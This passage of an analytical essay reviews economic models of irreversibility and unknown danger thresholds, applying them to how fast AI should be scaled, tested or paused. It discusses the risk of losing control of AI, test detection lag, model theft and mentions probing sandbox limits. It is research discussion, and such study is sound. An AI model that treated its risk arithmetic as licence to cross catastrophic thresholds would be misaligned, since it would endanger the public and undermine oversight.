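Attitudes to risk create another exception. Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000) model people who consume something that may turn out to be toxic while scientists learn how toxic it is. Expecting to learn more leads them to cut back early only if their "prudence", roughly the strength of their motive to save against uncertainty, is more than twice their aversion to risk. In a standard family of preferences, anyone who would refuse an even chance of doubling or halving their consumption fails this condition. These fairly cautious people consume more now if they expect to learn, presumably because learning will help them manage the damage later.

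These exceptions probably matter little for catastrophic harm. In each, the decision maker takes the first step, learns something and then adjusts, by hiring differently or consuming less, but after a catastrophe there may be nothing left to adjust. The exceptions matter more for the ordinary costs of scaling. For example, *Irreversible environmental investments with uncertain benefit levels* (Viscusi, 1988) finds that when it is expensive to add to an investment later, the best initial scale can be larger than a short-sighted planner would choose. That may be a good reason to build a large data centre early, but it does not bear on whether to train a dangerous model in it.

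### Information that comes only from acting

Arrow and Fisher assumed that information arrives whether or not the planner develops the land. In 1984, Freeman and, independently, Miller and Lad pointed out that information sometimes comes only from development. Fisher and Hanemann accept that this strengthens the case for some development. Their example is oil off the California coast, where drilling is the likely way to find out whether there is enough oil to sell. They think such cases are less common than they seem, because the main uncertainty about wild land is usually the value of preserving it, and biologists can study that without developing it.

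How much development it takes to get the information matters too. Suppose the developer in the two-period example could scale by a fraction *f* now, with gains and losses in proportion, and would then learn whether the rest was safe. The expected value would be 4*f* + 7(1 − *f*), or 7 − 3*f*. If a tenth of the full step were enough to learn this, the expected value would be 6.7. If half were needed, it would be 5.5, still better than scaling fully at once. So even when information comes only from acting, the best policy may be to take a small step first.

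But this assumes that half a step does half the harm. If there is a danger threshold, a small step may do no harm or cause the entire loss, and a harmless small step may reveal little about the next one.

Tewari (2026), in *Pilot Early, Commit Late*, models a choice of this kind for companies that are adopting AI. A company can deploy a system fully now, run a limited pilot, or wait and decide next period, when it will know how good the available AI has become. Let *k* be the company's own skill at using AI, *m* the quality of AI today, *M* its uncertain quality next period, and *I* the cost of full deployment. If discounting and a scale factor are left out, the values are:

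- Deploy: *km* − *I* + (*k* + *d*)[*m* + *r*(E[*M*] − *m*)]
- Wait: E[max(*kM* − *I*, 0)]
- Pilot: −*p* + E[max((*k* + *l*)*M* − *I*, 0)]

Here *d* is the skill gained from full deployment, *l* is the skill gained from a pilot, *p* is the cost of the pilot, and *r* is the share of later improvements that an existing system can absorb. For illustration, suppose *k* and *m* are 1, *I* is 2, *d* is 0.2, *l* is 0.5, *p* is 0.2, *r* is 0.4, and *M* is equally likely to be 1 or 3. Deploying is then worth 0.68, waiting 0.50 and the pilot 1.05.

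If *M* is instead 0.5 or 3.5, its average is the same but the outcome is less certain. Deploying is still worth 0.68, while the value of waiting rises to 0.75 and that of the pilot to about 1.43. Tewari proves in general that uncertainty helps a company that can walk away from a bad outcome and makes no difference to one that has already committed itself. He also shows that a pilot is worth more than waiting exactly when the skill it builds is worth more than the pilot costs, so uncertainty alone does not justify one.

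Tewari's model is about businesses adopting AI, and it includes neither catastrophes nor competitors. A company can lose at most *p* on a pilot. Making the bad outcome worse doesn't change the pilot's value, because the company would abandon the project anyway. A hazardous test of an AI system near a danger threshold has no such limit on losses, and it becomes less attractive as the possible loss grows. Tewari's model supports learning before committing, but not the idea that greater danger calls for bolder experiments.

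### Irreversible losses from waiting

Waiting can also cause losses that a developer can't reverse. A company may lose its lead for good, and people who would have benefited from a better model this year may not be alive next year. The OECD notes that either choice in a decision can have irreversible effects, because the costs of a policy may be as permanent as the loss of the benefits it protects.

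In the two-period example, waiting for free information is better than scaling now as long as the delay reduces the later gain by less than about 43%, since 0.57 × 7 is about 4. The same threshold applies to the probability that delay rules out scaling altogether. With a loss of 1,000, waiting to learn is better than scaling now even if the delay eliminates the whole gain, and the worst outcome of waiting is forgoing that gain.

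It also matters who bears the loss from waiting. If a rival takes a company's customers, those customers may still get a good model, so most of the loss from a lost lead falls on the company. A delayed medical discovery is a loss to everyone. Someone deciding for the public should count the delayed discovery in full and the lost lead only so far as it affects safety, for example because the rival is more careless.

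### What a pause teaches without testing

The cases so far assume that waiting teaches the developer either everything or nothing. Suppose instead that a pause without any tests of the near-threshold model has probability *w* of revealing whether scaling is safe. Waiting is then worth 1 + 6*w*, which is better than scaling now only if *w* is above one half. A developer that wants to pause to gain information therefore needs some idea of where that information will come from.

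One source is interpretability, research into how a model's internal computations produce its behavior. Researchers can do much of this work on a model that has no tools or network connection, so it adds little risk. It could help most where ordinary tests are weakest, in showing whether a model failed a task because it lacked the ability or because it held back. But researchers have no established way to certify from a model's internals that a dangerous ability is absent, so one period of this work might change the developer's estimate without establishing whether the model has the ability.

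Tests of smaller models are safer because those models are probably well below the threshold. The results show how abilities have grown so far, but they help predict a larger model's abilities only if the trend continues. They are least useful for abilities that appear suddenly, which are also the ones a developer most needs warning about.

A developer can learn a lot by waiting for others to scale first. If another company releases a similar model and nothing terrible happens for a year, that is some evidence that scaling to the same level is safe. But if every developer waits, none of them gets this evidence, and if one crosses the threshold, the others learn where it was only after the harm has reached them too.

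A pause reveals much less about the near-threshold model itself, because waiting does not show what harder probing would draw out of it. It also does not show how a larger model would behave, since nobody has built one. These answers may change during the pause as new tools appear and defenders fix the flaws that existing models would exploit.

Waiting can be worthwhile even if the developer learns nothing. If the developer used the pause to build safeguards that cut the chance of the loss from 30% to 15%, waiting would be worth 0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 20 = 5.5, which is more than the 4 from scaling now. This argument differs from Arrow and Fisher's, and it depends on whether the safeguards work.

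A developer should also accept a lower test hazard when it might learn from a pause. If *w* is 0.75, waiting without a test is worth 5.5 and a test adds at most 1.5, so the break-even hazard falls from 50% to 25%. When *w* is 0.9, it falls to 10%.

The developer can also pause first and test only if the pause leaves the question open. If a second period of delay loses no value, this is worth 7 − 6*h*(1 − *w*), compared with 7 − 6*h* for testing at once. With *h* and *w* both at one half, pausing first is worth 5.5 and testing at once is worth 4. A longer delay would reduce this advantage, but would remove it only if it lowered the value by 1.5.

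## Models in which a danger threshold is found only by crossing it

A pause has quasi-option value only if information arrives during it. Environmental economists have also studied the opposite case, in which people learn nothing by waiting and can find a threshold only by crossing it. The threshold's location is fixed but unknown, and each step forward either is safe or causes irreversible harm.

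Tsur and Zemel (1994), in *Uncertainty and Irreversibility in Groundwater Resource Management*, studied an underground reservoir that natural inflow slowly refills. The reservoir becomes useless, for example because salt water gets in, if the stock of water falls below some critical level. This can happen only when the stock drops below its lowest level so far, since every higher level has already proved safe.

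If the planner knows the critical level, the best plan leads to the same long-run stock from any starting point. When the level is unknown, there is a range of stocks at which the best plan is to pump out exactly what flows in. Tsur and Zemel call this range an equilibrium interval. Two planners with the same beliefs and costs can therefore be right to keep different stocks because their histories differ. Tsur and Zemel reach the same result for air pollution in *Accounting for global warming risks*.

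These results depend on assuming that a level that was safe once stays safe, so staying at that level carries no risk. Other economists instead give the disaster a yearly probability that depends on the current pollution level. Diekert (2017), in *Threatening thresholds*, objects that in such models the disaster eventually happens even if everybody stops polluting.

### The stopping rule

Suppose a developer scales along a single axis of capability, starting at 0, and thinks the danger threshold is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and *W*. The developer gains *b* for each unit of advance. If it crosses the threshold, it loses *L* and the advance ends.

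A developer that has reached *x* without harm knows that the threshold lies somewhere in the remaining range, *W* − *x*. A further small step of size *e* gains *be* and crosses the threshold with probability *e*/(*W* − *x*), so its expected loss is *eL*/(*W* − *x*). The step is worth taking only if

*W* − *x* > *L*/*b*.

The developer should therefore continue only while the untested range exceeds the loss divided by the gain per unit. It needs to consider only the next small step, because each step is riskier than the one before, so if the next isn't worth taking, no later one is either.

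With *W* = 10 and *b* = 1, a developer facing a loss of 4 should stop at 6. It should accept the 60% chance of crossing the threshold on the way because the loss is less than half of the 10 it could gain from the whole range. With a loss of 9 it should stop at 1, after a 10% chance of crossing, and with a loss of 10 or more it should never move. In general, the first step is worth taking only if the loss is smaller than *bW*, the gain from travelling the entire range safely. The loss from an irreversible catastrophe would presumably be far larger than *bW*.

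Liski and Salanié's *Catastrophes, delays, and learning* (2026) gives the general form of this rule, which is to advance while the marginal gain exceeds the hazard rate times the damage. The damage grows with *x* if a catastrophe also wipes out everything the developer has gained so far. It is then *L* + *bx*, and the developer with a loss of 4 should stop at 3 instead of 6.

### What survival says about the next step

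If the threshold is equally likely to lie anywhere in a range, each safe step raises the chance that the next one will cross it. In the example, the first unit of advance has a 10% chance of crossing the threshold. After eight safe units, the ninth has a 50% chance, because the threshold must lie in one of the two units that are left.

This is still true if there may be no threshold. Suppose the developer initially thinks there is a 50% chance that no threshold exists. After eight safe units, it should raise that probability to 83%, but the hazard per unit will also have risen, from 5% for the first to about 8% for the ninth.

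Lemoine and Traeger (2014), in *Watch Your Step*, added a threshold of this kind to a model of the climate and the economy. Crossing it permanently changes how the climate behaves, and they found that this risk lowers the optimal peak warming by up to 0.5 °C. Their 2012 working paper, *Tipping Points and Ambiguity in the Economics of Climate Change*, assumes that the threshold is equally likely to lie anywhere between the highest temperature so far and 4.27 °C of warming. In 2005 that range began at about 0.7 °C, so another half a degree of warming had a 14% chance of crossing the threshold. If the temperature rose two degrees from there without crossing it, the next half a degree would have a 32% chance.

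Even the most cautious policy in their base case lets warming peak at 2.8 °C, which implies a nearly 60% chance of crossing the threshold. This risk is acceptable in their model because society can adapt to the new climate and carry on. The result wouldn't apply to a catastrophe that left nobody to adapt.

The answer changes a lot with priors other than the even spread. The table gives the best place to stop for three priors, each with an average threshold of about 5, when the gain is 1 per unit. The percentages are the chance of crossing the threshold before stopping.

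| Prior for the threshold | Loss of 4 | Loss of 9 | Loss of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly spread from 0 to 10 | 6.0 (60%) | 1.0 (10%) | Never start |
| Bell curve, standard deviation 2 | 4.0 (30%) | 2.6 (11%) | 1.6 (4%) |
| Exponential (no upper limit) | Never stop (100%) | Never start | Never start |

The bell curve has thin tails, so the threshold is unlikely to lie very near the start. The developer can take a small first step at little risk, even when the loss is 20, but the hazard climbs quickly after that. With the exponential prior, the hazard is the same at every point, so a safe record doesn't change the risk of the next step. A developer that finds the first step worthwhile will therefore find every later step worthwhile and eventually cross the threshold.

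Some open-ended priors have even longer tails, and the hazard then falls with distance, so looking only one step ahead no longer gives the right answer. If the hazard at *x* is 2/(5 + *x*), the average threshold is again 5, and with a loss of 9 the developer should not start. But a developer that got past 4 without harm should keep going forever. It has no more skill or knowledge than a developer at the start, only better luck, but under its prior that luck is strong evidence that the threshold is farther away.

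The width of the range matters as much as its shape. Lemoine and Traeger find that as they raise the upper limit for the threshold, the best policy approaches the one for a world without a threshold. In the stopping rule, with a loss of 9, widening the range from 10 to 20 moves the stopping point from 1 to 11. A developer that widened its range to express how little it knows would therefore scale further. That seems perverse and is a good reason not to treat an even spread as a neutral way to represent ignorance.

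### One large step or several small ones

The stopping rule does not depend on the size of the steps. The chance of crossing the threshold somewhere between 0 and 6 is 60% whether the developer reaches 6 in one step or sixty. Diekert proves that a single decision maker who prefers benefits sooner should either make the whole advance at once or never move, because splitting it up delays the gains without reducing the risk.

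Diekert calls this kind of learning "affirmative" because each step shows whether the new level is safe, but not how close the threshold is. He compares it to blowing up a balloon. People who have seen many balloons know roughly how large they get, but not at what size a particular one will burst.

He also finds that "the more the decision maker knows, the less she wants to learn". For illustration, suppose a user's benefit is proportional to its use of a resource, the threshold is equally likely to lie anywhere up to 10, and next year's benefit counts 90% as much as this year's. A user that knows of no safe level should jump to 5.6, with a 56% chance of ruin. A user that knows 3 is safe should move to 5.4, with a 34% chance of ruin. A user already at 5.3 or above should stay there, since it has more to lose and less to gain from going further.

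The argument for one jump assumes that overshooting the threshold by a lot is no worse than overshooting by a little. Diekert shows that the decision maker may advance in several steps if damage grows strongly enough with the overshoot. This might apply to AI, where a model far beyond the threshold could be harder to contain than one just past it. But if a model just past the threshold already causes an irreversible loss, the difference hardly matters.

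Reversible harm changes the problem more. In *Repeated Experimentation to Learn About a Flow-Pollutant Threshold* (Groeneveld, Springborn and Costello, 2014), a manager who crosses the threshold can repair the damage at some cost. Each crossing shows that the threshold lies below the level just tried, so the manager can close in on it from both sides. The paper's calculations suggest that the best sequence of experiments can cross the same threshold several times. A developer can look for the limits of a sandbox this way if escapes are easy to clean up, but not for the danger threshold.

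Diekert also considers several users of one resource. Each user keeps all of any extra amount it takes but shares the loss with everyone else if the threshold is crossed, so users who experiment usually take too large a step. But if the current safe level is valuable enough, staying at it can be each user's best choice as long as the others do the same. There is always another equilibrium in which everyone takes what is left because they expect everyone else to. For AI developers, this suggests that useful existing models make mutual restraint easier, although developers would still have to trust one another.

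### When harm appears long after the crossing

In the models discussed so far, harm immediately follows crossing the threshold, so a developer that sees no harm knows it has not crossed. With AI, the harm may be delayed. For example, thieves might copy a dangerous AI system months before they use it.

Liski and Salanié assume that crossing the threshold triggers a catastrophe that occurs only after a random delay, and that nobody can observe the trigger. They compare this to a skater on thin ice, who can still turn back between the first crack and the moment the ice gives way. They define the "legacy of the past" as the probability that past steps have already triggered the catastrophe, given that it has not yet occurred. If *F* is the prior probability of having crossed, all in one step, and the delay is exponential with mean *m*, the legacy after a time *t* without harm is

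*F*e^(−*t*/*m*) / [1 − *F* + *F*e^(−*t*/*m*)].

The developer that advanced to 6 had a 60% chance of crossing the threshold. If harm takes one year on average to appear, a year without harm lowers the chance that it has crossed from 60% to 36%, and three such years lower it to 7%. If harm takes ten years on average, one year without harm lowers the chance only to 58%, and three years to 53%, so the absence of harm is almost no evidence of safety. A developer that keeps scaling during those years also raises its chance of having crossed faster than the years without harm lower it.

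Delay also changes the stopping rule, in a direction that may seem surprising. A developer can't trigger a catastrophe that it has already triggered, so a high legacy makes the next step less likely to be the one that does the damage. If the loss is a fixed amount and discounting is ignored, the developer should continue while

*b*(*W* − *x*) > (1 − legacy) × *L*.

If the developer scales much faster than harm can appear, the legacy is *x*/*W*, and the condition becomes *bW* > *L* at every point. The developer with a loss of 9, which should have stopped at 1, now goes through the whole range and is certain to cross the threshold. It collects the full gain of 10 before it loses 9. Liski and Salanié call this fatalism and show that it is the best policy when little can be done to reduce the damage. In this example, though, fatalism never justifies a step when the loss exceeds *bW*, because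 the legacy can't be larger than *x*/*W*.

The best policy is quite different if pulling back makes the eventual damage much smaller. In Liski and Salanié's example, a pandemic may overwhelm hospitals. A planner who puts a high value on lives should impose an early lockdown, wait until the absence of a collapse makes it less likely that one has already been triggered, and then let infections rise again, possibly above their earlier level. A higher legacy calls for a stricter lockdown. For an AI developer, pulling back might mean withdrawing a model or cutting its access to networks, which would help only while the developer still controlled every copy.

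### A warning before the threshold

All of these models assume that nothing changes as the threshold gets closer. Suppose instead that a reliable warning appears one unit before the threshold, and that the developer advances in steps of less than one unit. The developer can then stop at the warning, and with *W* = 10 and *b* = 1 it gains about 4 on average, however large the loss from crossing would have been. Small steps are valuable here because a large one could skip past both the warning and the threshold.

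If the warning fails altogether with probability *q*, the stopping rule becomes approximately

*W* − 1 − *x* > *qL*/*b*.

The warning in effect multiplies the loss by the warning's failure rate. If the loss is 1,000 and the warning fails 1% of the time, the effective loss is 10, so the developer still should not start. If the warning fails 0.1% of the time, the effective loss is 1, and the developer can advance to 8 with less than a 0.1% chance of crossing the threshold. Some algorithms with safety proofs rely on signals like this from below the threshold.

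AI developers have some possible warning signs, such as a model completing most of the steps of an attack, or small accidents in a sandbox. But it is hard to know how often these signs fail to appear before a threshold is crossed. By the rule of three, showing that a sign fails less than 0.1% of the time would require about 3,000 thresholds that it appeared before without a miss, and developers don't have a record of even one catastrophic threshold.

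### Applying the models to AI

The stopping rule requires a prior, and nobody has measured one for AI, so *W* = 10 in the example is only illustrative. Diekert assumes that people have already learned what they can from similar resources, just as they have learned from other balloons, but there are no earlier cases of AI systems crossing a catastrophic threshold. Lemoine and Traeger call even climate thresholds "guesstimates", although climate scientists have physical models and a long temperature record.

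Danger from AI also can't be measured on a single scale, because it involves distinct skills such as hacking and biology. Temperature is one number, so "the highest level so far" has a clear meaning. But two AI models with the same average score may have quite different mixes of skills, and one of them may have a mix that nobody has tested.

A safe level of AI capability may also not stay safe, because better tools can make an existing model more dangerous. Lemoine and Traeger face a similar problem in modeling the climate, where past emissions keep warming the planet for a time. Their best policy holds the temperature at the highest safe level for most of a century only if this delayed warming is left out.

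*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) distinguishes step hazard, the hazard of advancing to a stronger AI system, from state hazard, the hazard of having a system of a given strength in the world. Slowing down leaves the step hazard unchanged and adds months of state hazard. Models with an unknown threshold and no delay include only step hazard, so they can make staying put look safer than it is. Gan's figures come from the judgments of a forecasting group, the AI Futures Project, not from measurements.

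The rule can still help a developer work out what it would have to believe for another step to be worthwhile. If the loss is 1,000 times the gain from that step, the chance that the step crosses the threshold must be below 0.1%. With an evenly spread prior, the untested range must then be more than 1,000 times as long as the step.

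## Economic models of how fast to develop AI while learning its dangers

The threshold models in the last section come from research on groundwater, climate and shared resources. Economists and philosophers have also modeled AI itself, mostly to work out how fast to develop or release it while people are still learning how dangerous it is. Some of these models support moving early and others support waiting, mainly because they make different assumptions about where information comes from and how much is lost in a month of delay.

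### State hazard and step hazard

Delay can make a catastrophe more likely because some of the risk, which Gan calls state hazard, builds up with each month that a system of a given capability is in use. Gan distinguishes this from step hazard, which builds up with each unit of capability gained. Gan compares state hazard to the risk of each day spent high up on a climb, and step hazard to the risk of each stretch of rock. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) traces the distinction to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*.

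Let *h*(*F*) be the state hazard at capability *F*, *k*(*F*) the step hazard, and *t*′(*F*) the time that the developer spends per unit of capability. If safety does not improve along the way, the cumulative hazard is

*H* = ∫ *h*(*F*) *t*′(*F*) d*F* + ∫ *k*(*F*) d*F*,

and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−*H*). Time appears only in the state-hazard integral. A developer that goes half as fast doubles that integral, but it still trains its way through the same range of capability, so the step hazard stays the same.

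Suppose the state hazard is a constant 0.01 per month and the step hazard adds up to 0.10 over the whole range. A developer that crosses the range in 12 months has a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe, and one that takes 24 months has a 29% chance. If the slower developer used the time to halve both hazards, its chance would be 16%. Slowing down therefore reduces risk only if someone uses the extra months to lower the hazards.

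### Learning by waiting and learning by doing

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, assume that society learns about a new technology's risks over time, and the best policy in their model is to adopt it gradually. Gans (2025), in *How Learning about Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, considers a society that discovers harms by using the technology. Learning through use generally favors faster adoption, because slow adoption delays the discovery of harms. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, call these two routes learning by waiting and learning by doing.

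The best time to release an AI system can depend on how society learns whether it is dangerous. Suppose a system has a 20% chance of being dangerous. Releasing it to everyone gains 1 this year and 5 in later years if it is safe, and loses 10 this year and 50 later if it is dangerous. If society will learn which is true in a year whatever it does, it should wait and then release the system only if it is safe, which has an expected value of 4.

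Now suppose that society learns only from use, and that releasing the system to a tenth of users is enough to learn whether it is dangerous. Without a trial, society would never release the system and would get 0. The trial loses 0.12 on average and then makes the 4 available, so it is worth doing. If society can't undo the trial, a dangerous system goes on harming that tenth of users. The trial then loses another 1 on average but is still worth doing, unless it has to cover more than about 36% of users.

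Learning by doing is a reasonable assumption for harms such as bad medical advice, which show up in small numbers and which a company can correct, but a poor one for irreversible catastrophe, because a trial large enough to reveal the danger might also cause the catastrophe.

### A speed limit that moves with the evidence

In Koh and Sanguanmoo's model, a company decides in each period how far to scale a technology that is either good or bad, and it can never scale back. Information accumulates with both scale and time, and the two can interact. For example, a side effect may become visible only after enough time has passed. The company knows at least as much as the regulator, but it is too willing to take risks because it ignores some of society's losses or gets an outsized share of the gains.

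The regulator works out the development path it would choose if it controlled the technology and had only its own information. It then forbids the company to go beyond that path at any date, and adjusts the limit as new information arrives. Below the limit, the company pays nothing and can go as slowly as it likes. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that no other policy has a better worst case, whatever the company knows and however willing it is to take risks.

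If the company knows nothing that the regulator doesn't, no policy can do better than the regulator's own path. If the company knows more, it may choose to stay below the limit. Suppose it counts all of its gains but only half of society's losses. Any step the company considers a bad bet must then be a worse bet for society, so society benefits whenever the company holds back.

If the technology has finitely many levels, this is also the only policy with that worst-case guarantee that the regulator would never have reason to replace partway through. But the proof doesn't determine where the limit should be, which Koh and Sanguanmoo leave to democratic deliberation. They also assume that companies err towards risk, and a limit does nothing about a company that is too cautious.

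Koh and Sanguanmoo say that a 2023 open letter calling for a pause in giant AI experiments looks premature in hindsight, because stronger systems have not caused significant harm and scaling has taught people a great deal. If harm can take years to appear, as in Liski and Salanié's model, the absence of harm so far is weaker evidence than they imply.

### How far tests lag behind capability

A limit that depends on evidence also depends on how much the tests miss. In their model, Bova and colleagues estimate an AI system's level of danger as the highest level that any test detects, which can be below the true level but never above it. The bias of this estimate is its average minus the true level. The detection lag is how far AI advances past a threshold before a test detects the crossing.

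If tests have the same sensitivity *r* at every level of danger, they underestimate a system's danger by 1/*r* on average and, in 5% of cases, by more than 3/*r*. To be 95% confident that a system is below the threshold, a regulator has to stop when the system's estimated danger is 1.5 units below the threshold if *r* = 2, or six units below if *r* = 0.5.

The lag is measured in capability, so slowing development shrinks it only if evaluators use the time to build better tests. Bova and colleagues recommend dividing the money between tests near the current frontier, which keep the estimate up to date, and tests for more severe dangers, which limit how far a system could go past a threshold unnoticed.

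### How long to wait, and for whom

Learning is not the only argument for moving early. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, considers only the interests of people alive today. He assumes that they have 40 years left on average without superintelligence (an AI far more capable than people), and that a successful one would cure aging and raise this to about 1,400 years. If the only choice is to launch now or never, launching raises their life expectancy as long as the chance that it kills everyone is below 97%.

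If safety research lowers the risk over time, waiting becomes worthwhile. In Binder's earlier model, as Bostrom describes it, the best time to stop waiting is when the proportional rate of safety improvement equals the background hazard. Suppose the risk is now 50% and research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year. In the first year, the chance of success rises from 50% to about 55%, a proportional gain of a tenth, while about 2.5% of people die waiting. Waiting remains worthwhile for about nine years, until the risk is close to 20%.

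If research removed only 1% of the risk each year, these people should launch at once, because waiting would do them more harm than good. Very fast progress also shortens the best delay, because the risk soon becomes low. In Bostrom's tables, the best delay is usually less than ten years unless the initial risk is very high and progress is slow.

The answer changes if survival of the species matters more than the survival of people alive now. If the chance of extinction from other causes is 0.1% a year, the same calculation gives a wait of about 39 years, until the risk from AI is about 1%. Binder, who also considers humanity as a whole, was surprised by how easily accepting a risk of a few percent could be rational.

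In a preface to the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom advises readers not to fixate on the numbers and says he left out the perspective of minimizing existential risk. A critic on LessWrong objected that the calculation assumes away almost every moral and practical problem. Bostrom replied that he does not endorse the calculation's perspective all things considered, but that it may be one part of a more plausible view.

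Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, reach a much more cautious conclusion by asking what a planner should do for humanity as a whole. If the risk of extinction can't fall to zero, their planner may prefer not to develop transformative AI at all. The result depends on whether there is a limit to how good a year of life can be. If the best possible year is worth 10% more than a year today, the planner should accept at most a 9% one-off risk of extinction to get there, however rich people would become. Without a limit, enough economic growth could justify almost any risk.

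### Learning first and developing later

Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, studies a regulator that wants to promise that the monthly risk of permanently losing control of AI will stay within a set limit, and that no milestone will arrive more than 12 months later than it would at full speed. Twelve months is roughly how long a rival would need to catch up if the leader stopped. Nobody knows how productive safety research is, so both promises have to hold for every level of productivity that the regulator can't rule out.

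In Gan's model, a laboratory divides its computing power among customers, capability research and safety research. Safety research builds up knowledge *S*, which multiplies both state and step hazard by e^(−*S*) from then on. The hazard per month is therefore [*h*(*F*) + *k*(*F*) × speed] × e^(−*S*).

Gan takes his main inputs from the AI Futures Project's judgments rather than from data. The group thinks AI developed at full speed could go from fully automating software engineering to beating top experts at almost every cognitive task in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. It thinks a strict safety regime could lower this chance to about 40%. Gan assumes this regime is equivalent to a 12-month pause, and infers that a month of safety research at the usual share of computing power removes 8.3% of all later hazard.

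Without any safety knowledge, the final system's state hazard would be about 57 times the ceiling, which Gan sets at 0.049 a month. Safety research would have to halve the hazard nearly six times to bring it down to the ceiling. Each halving takes 2.9 months with all of the laboratory's computing power on safety, so this would take about 17 months. The deadline allows 30 months, including the 18 at full speed. If safety research is less than 0.57 times as productive as the group's judgments imply, no policy can therefore meet both the ceiling and the deadline.

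Gan's proposed policy, "learn-then-replay", comes fairly close to this limit. For the first 12 months, the laboratory puts all of its computing power into safety research and doesn't advance capability. In the model, its computing power doubles every six months, so it quadruples over the year. The laboratory can then follow the full-speed path exactly a year late, using one eighth of its computing power instead of one half and leaving seven eighths for safety research.

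This keeps both promises if productivity is at least 0.69 times the fitted value. At this "productivity bound", the chance of catastrophe is 8%, compared with 75% at full speed. Customers get nothing until month 30, so they lose all the value of the first two years of service and 13% of the value of five years.

The comparison probably understates the benefit, since the 75% assumes the full fitted productivity. At half that productivity, Gan estimates the full-speed risk at 93.5%. If research is as productive as the judgments imply, learn-then-replay leaves a risk of only 2%, while a version with 7.5 months of learning loses less service value (4.1% of the five-year total) but leaves a risk of 8%.

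The ceiling alone does little to limit the total risk, since a hazard of 0.049 a month for 30 months would mean a 77% chance of catastrophe. The risk under learn-then-replay is much lower because the hazard stays well below the ceiling for most of the period.

Gan's most fragile assumption is that what researchers learn from early systems still works on much stronger ones. If half of that knowledge is lost by the end, learn-then-replay needs safety research to be 1.07 times as productive as the group's judgments imply, so it would exceed the ceiling even if those judgments were exactly right. The 75% estimate is also much higher than some others, such as the medians of 5 to 10% in surveys of AI researchers that Gan cites. The required productivity is the same for these lower estimates, but only because he lowers the ceiling in proportion.

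Slowing down can increase the risk of catastrophe. Gan finds that if safety research achieves nothing, holding capability research to 7.7% of computing power raises the risk by 5.4 percentage points, because the laboratory spends longer with each dangerous system. In a version where the full-speed risk stays at 75%, the ceiling also raises the risk by 20 points when research is only a quarter as productive, because the laboratory spends many more months at a lower hazard.

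### Pausing early or late

Gan and Bostrom both favor a pause, but at nearly opposite times. Bostrom advises developers to be "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning they should build the system quickly and then pause before deploying it. He expects safety research to go fastest in the first weeks or months after researchers have the real system to study, and to stay fairly fast for about a year. In some of his scenarios, speeding up development to reach this period sooner is worthwhile.

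Gan calculates the value of a pause at any point in development. Let *m* be the fraction of later hazard that a month of safety research removes, *A* the cumulative hazard still ahead, and *w* the state hazard of the current system. A short pause lowers the cumulative hazard by *mA* − *w* per month. At the start, this reduction is 0.086 × 1.386 − 0.002, or about 0.117. It shrinks as development proceeds, because the current system becomes more dangerous and less hazard remains to be prevented. After month 15.9 of 18, a pause adds more hazard than it removes.

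Stronger systems could make safety research more productive, as Bostrom expects. The table gives Gan's results for a 12-month pause, after which the laboratory follows its original path.

| Productivity of safety research at the end, compared with the start | Early knowledge that still works at the end | Best month to start the pause | Risk if the pause starts at once | Risk with the best start |
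|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same | All | 0 | 15% | 15% |
| Three times as high | All | 0 | 15% | 15% |
| The same | Half | 2.1 | 31% | 31% |
| Three times as high | Half | 9.2 | 30% | 27% |

A threefold rise in productivity doesn't by itself justify waiting. It matters only if early knowledge also becomes outdated, and even then the gain is about three points. A much larger rise might favor a later pause, but nobody has measured one.

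A more basic difference is that in Bostrom's main models, catastrophe can happen only at launch. Building a system and keeping it in a laboratory adds no risk from AI in these models, so it is safe to develop the system at full speed until it is ready to launch. In Gan's scenario, three quarters of the hazard from full-speed development falls in the last three months before completion. Gan's assumption that development itself is dangerous seems closer to the truth for systems near a danger threshold, since AI systems reached real targets during tests in 2026, which makes it hard to believe that an undeployed system is harmless.

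### Competition between developers

Gan represents the rival only by the 12-month deadline and does not model its behavior. That deadline is already generous, because the AI Futures Project thinks the leading country is four to eight months ahead and that a rival would take longer than this to catch up only because its progress would slow near the frontier. If safety research is half as productive as the fitted value, a laboratory that slows down enough to meet the ceiling falls 25 months behind its full-speed schedule.

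Competition can also make each developer less careful than all of them would like. Suppose two developers race for a prize worth *V*, and each loses 20 if there is a catastrophe. The chance of a catastrophe is 10% if the winner was careful and 20% if it hurried, and a developer that hurries alone always wins. If both are careful, each can expect *V*/2 − 2. One that hurries alone can expect *V* − 4, so it gains by hurrying if *V* is more than 4. Both then hurry, and each can expect 2 less than if both had been careful. If each developer counted only half of its loss, it would gain by hurrying if *V* were more than 2.

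Binder thinks that spreading safety techniques may not always reduce existential risk, because selfish actors who value their own survival should accept riskier gambles than humanity should. A technique that cuts the risk from 90% to 50% might persuade such an actor to launch a system that it would otherwise have kept back.

A speed limit like Koh and Sanguanmoo's faces a similar difficulty, because it applies only to companies the regulator controls. Their theorem covers only one company. If a second company were outside the regulator's reach, the limit could let it take the lead, and the regulator would have to account for that when choosing the best path.

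### Adding a hazard from the tests themselves

None of these models includes harm caused by testing itself. In the models of Acemoglu and Lensman and of Gans, harm comes from adopting the technology. Bova and colleagues do not model harm at all. Gan counts testing as part of safety research, which can only lower the hazard. Koh and Sanguanmoo come closest because learning by doing is dangerous in their model, but the danger comes from scale. If testing a fixed system can cause harm, the regulator would also need to limit test intensity, and their proof does not cover two limits at once.

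Bostrom has a separate model of safety tests, in which a test returns a pass or a fail and has no other effect. The decision maker starts with seven equally likely levels of risk, from 1% to 99%, which average 50%. A system with risk *x* fails a test with probability *x*. If safety work did not change the risk between tests, one pass would lower the average estimate to about 20%, a second to 12% and a third to 9%. Bostrom notes that such tests can separate terrible systems from the rest but usually can't distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% one. They add only a small percentage to expected utility in his model, partly because he assumes they are rare and insensitive. A small risk of harm from testing could therefore outweigh their benefit.

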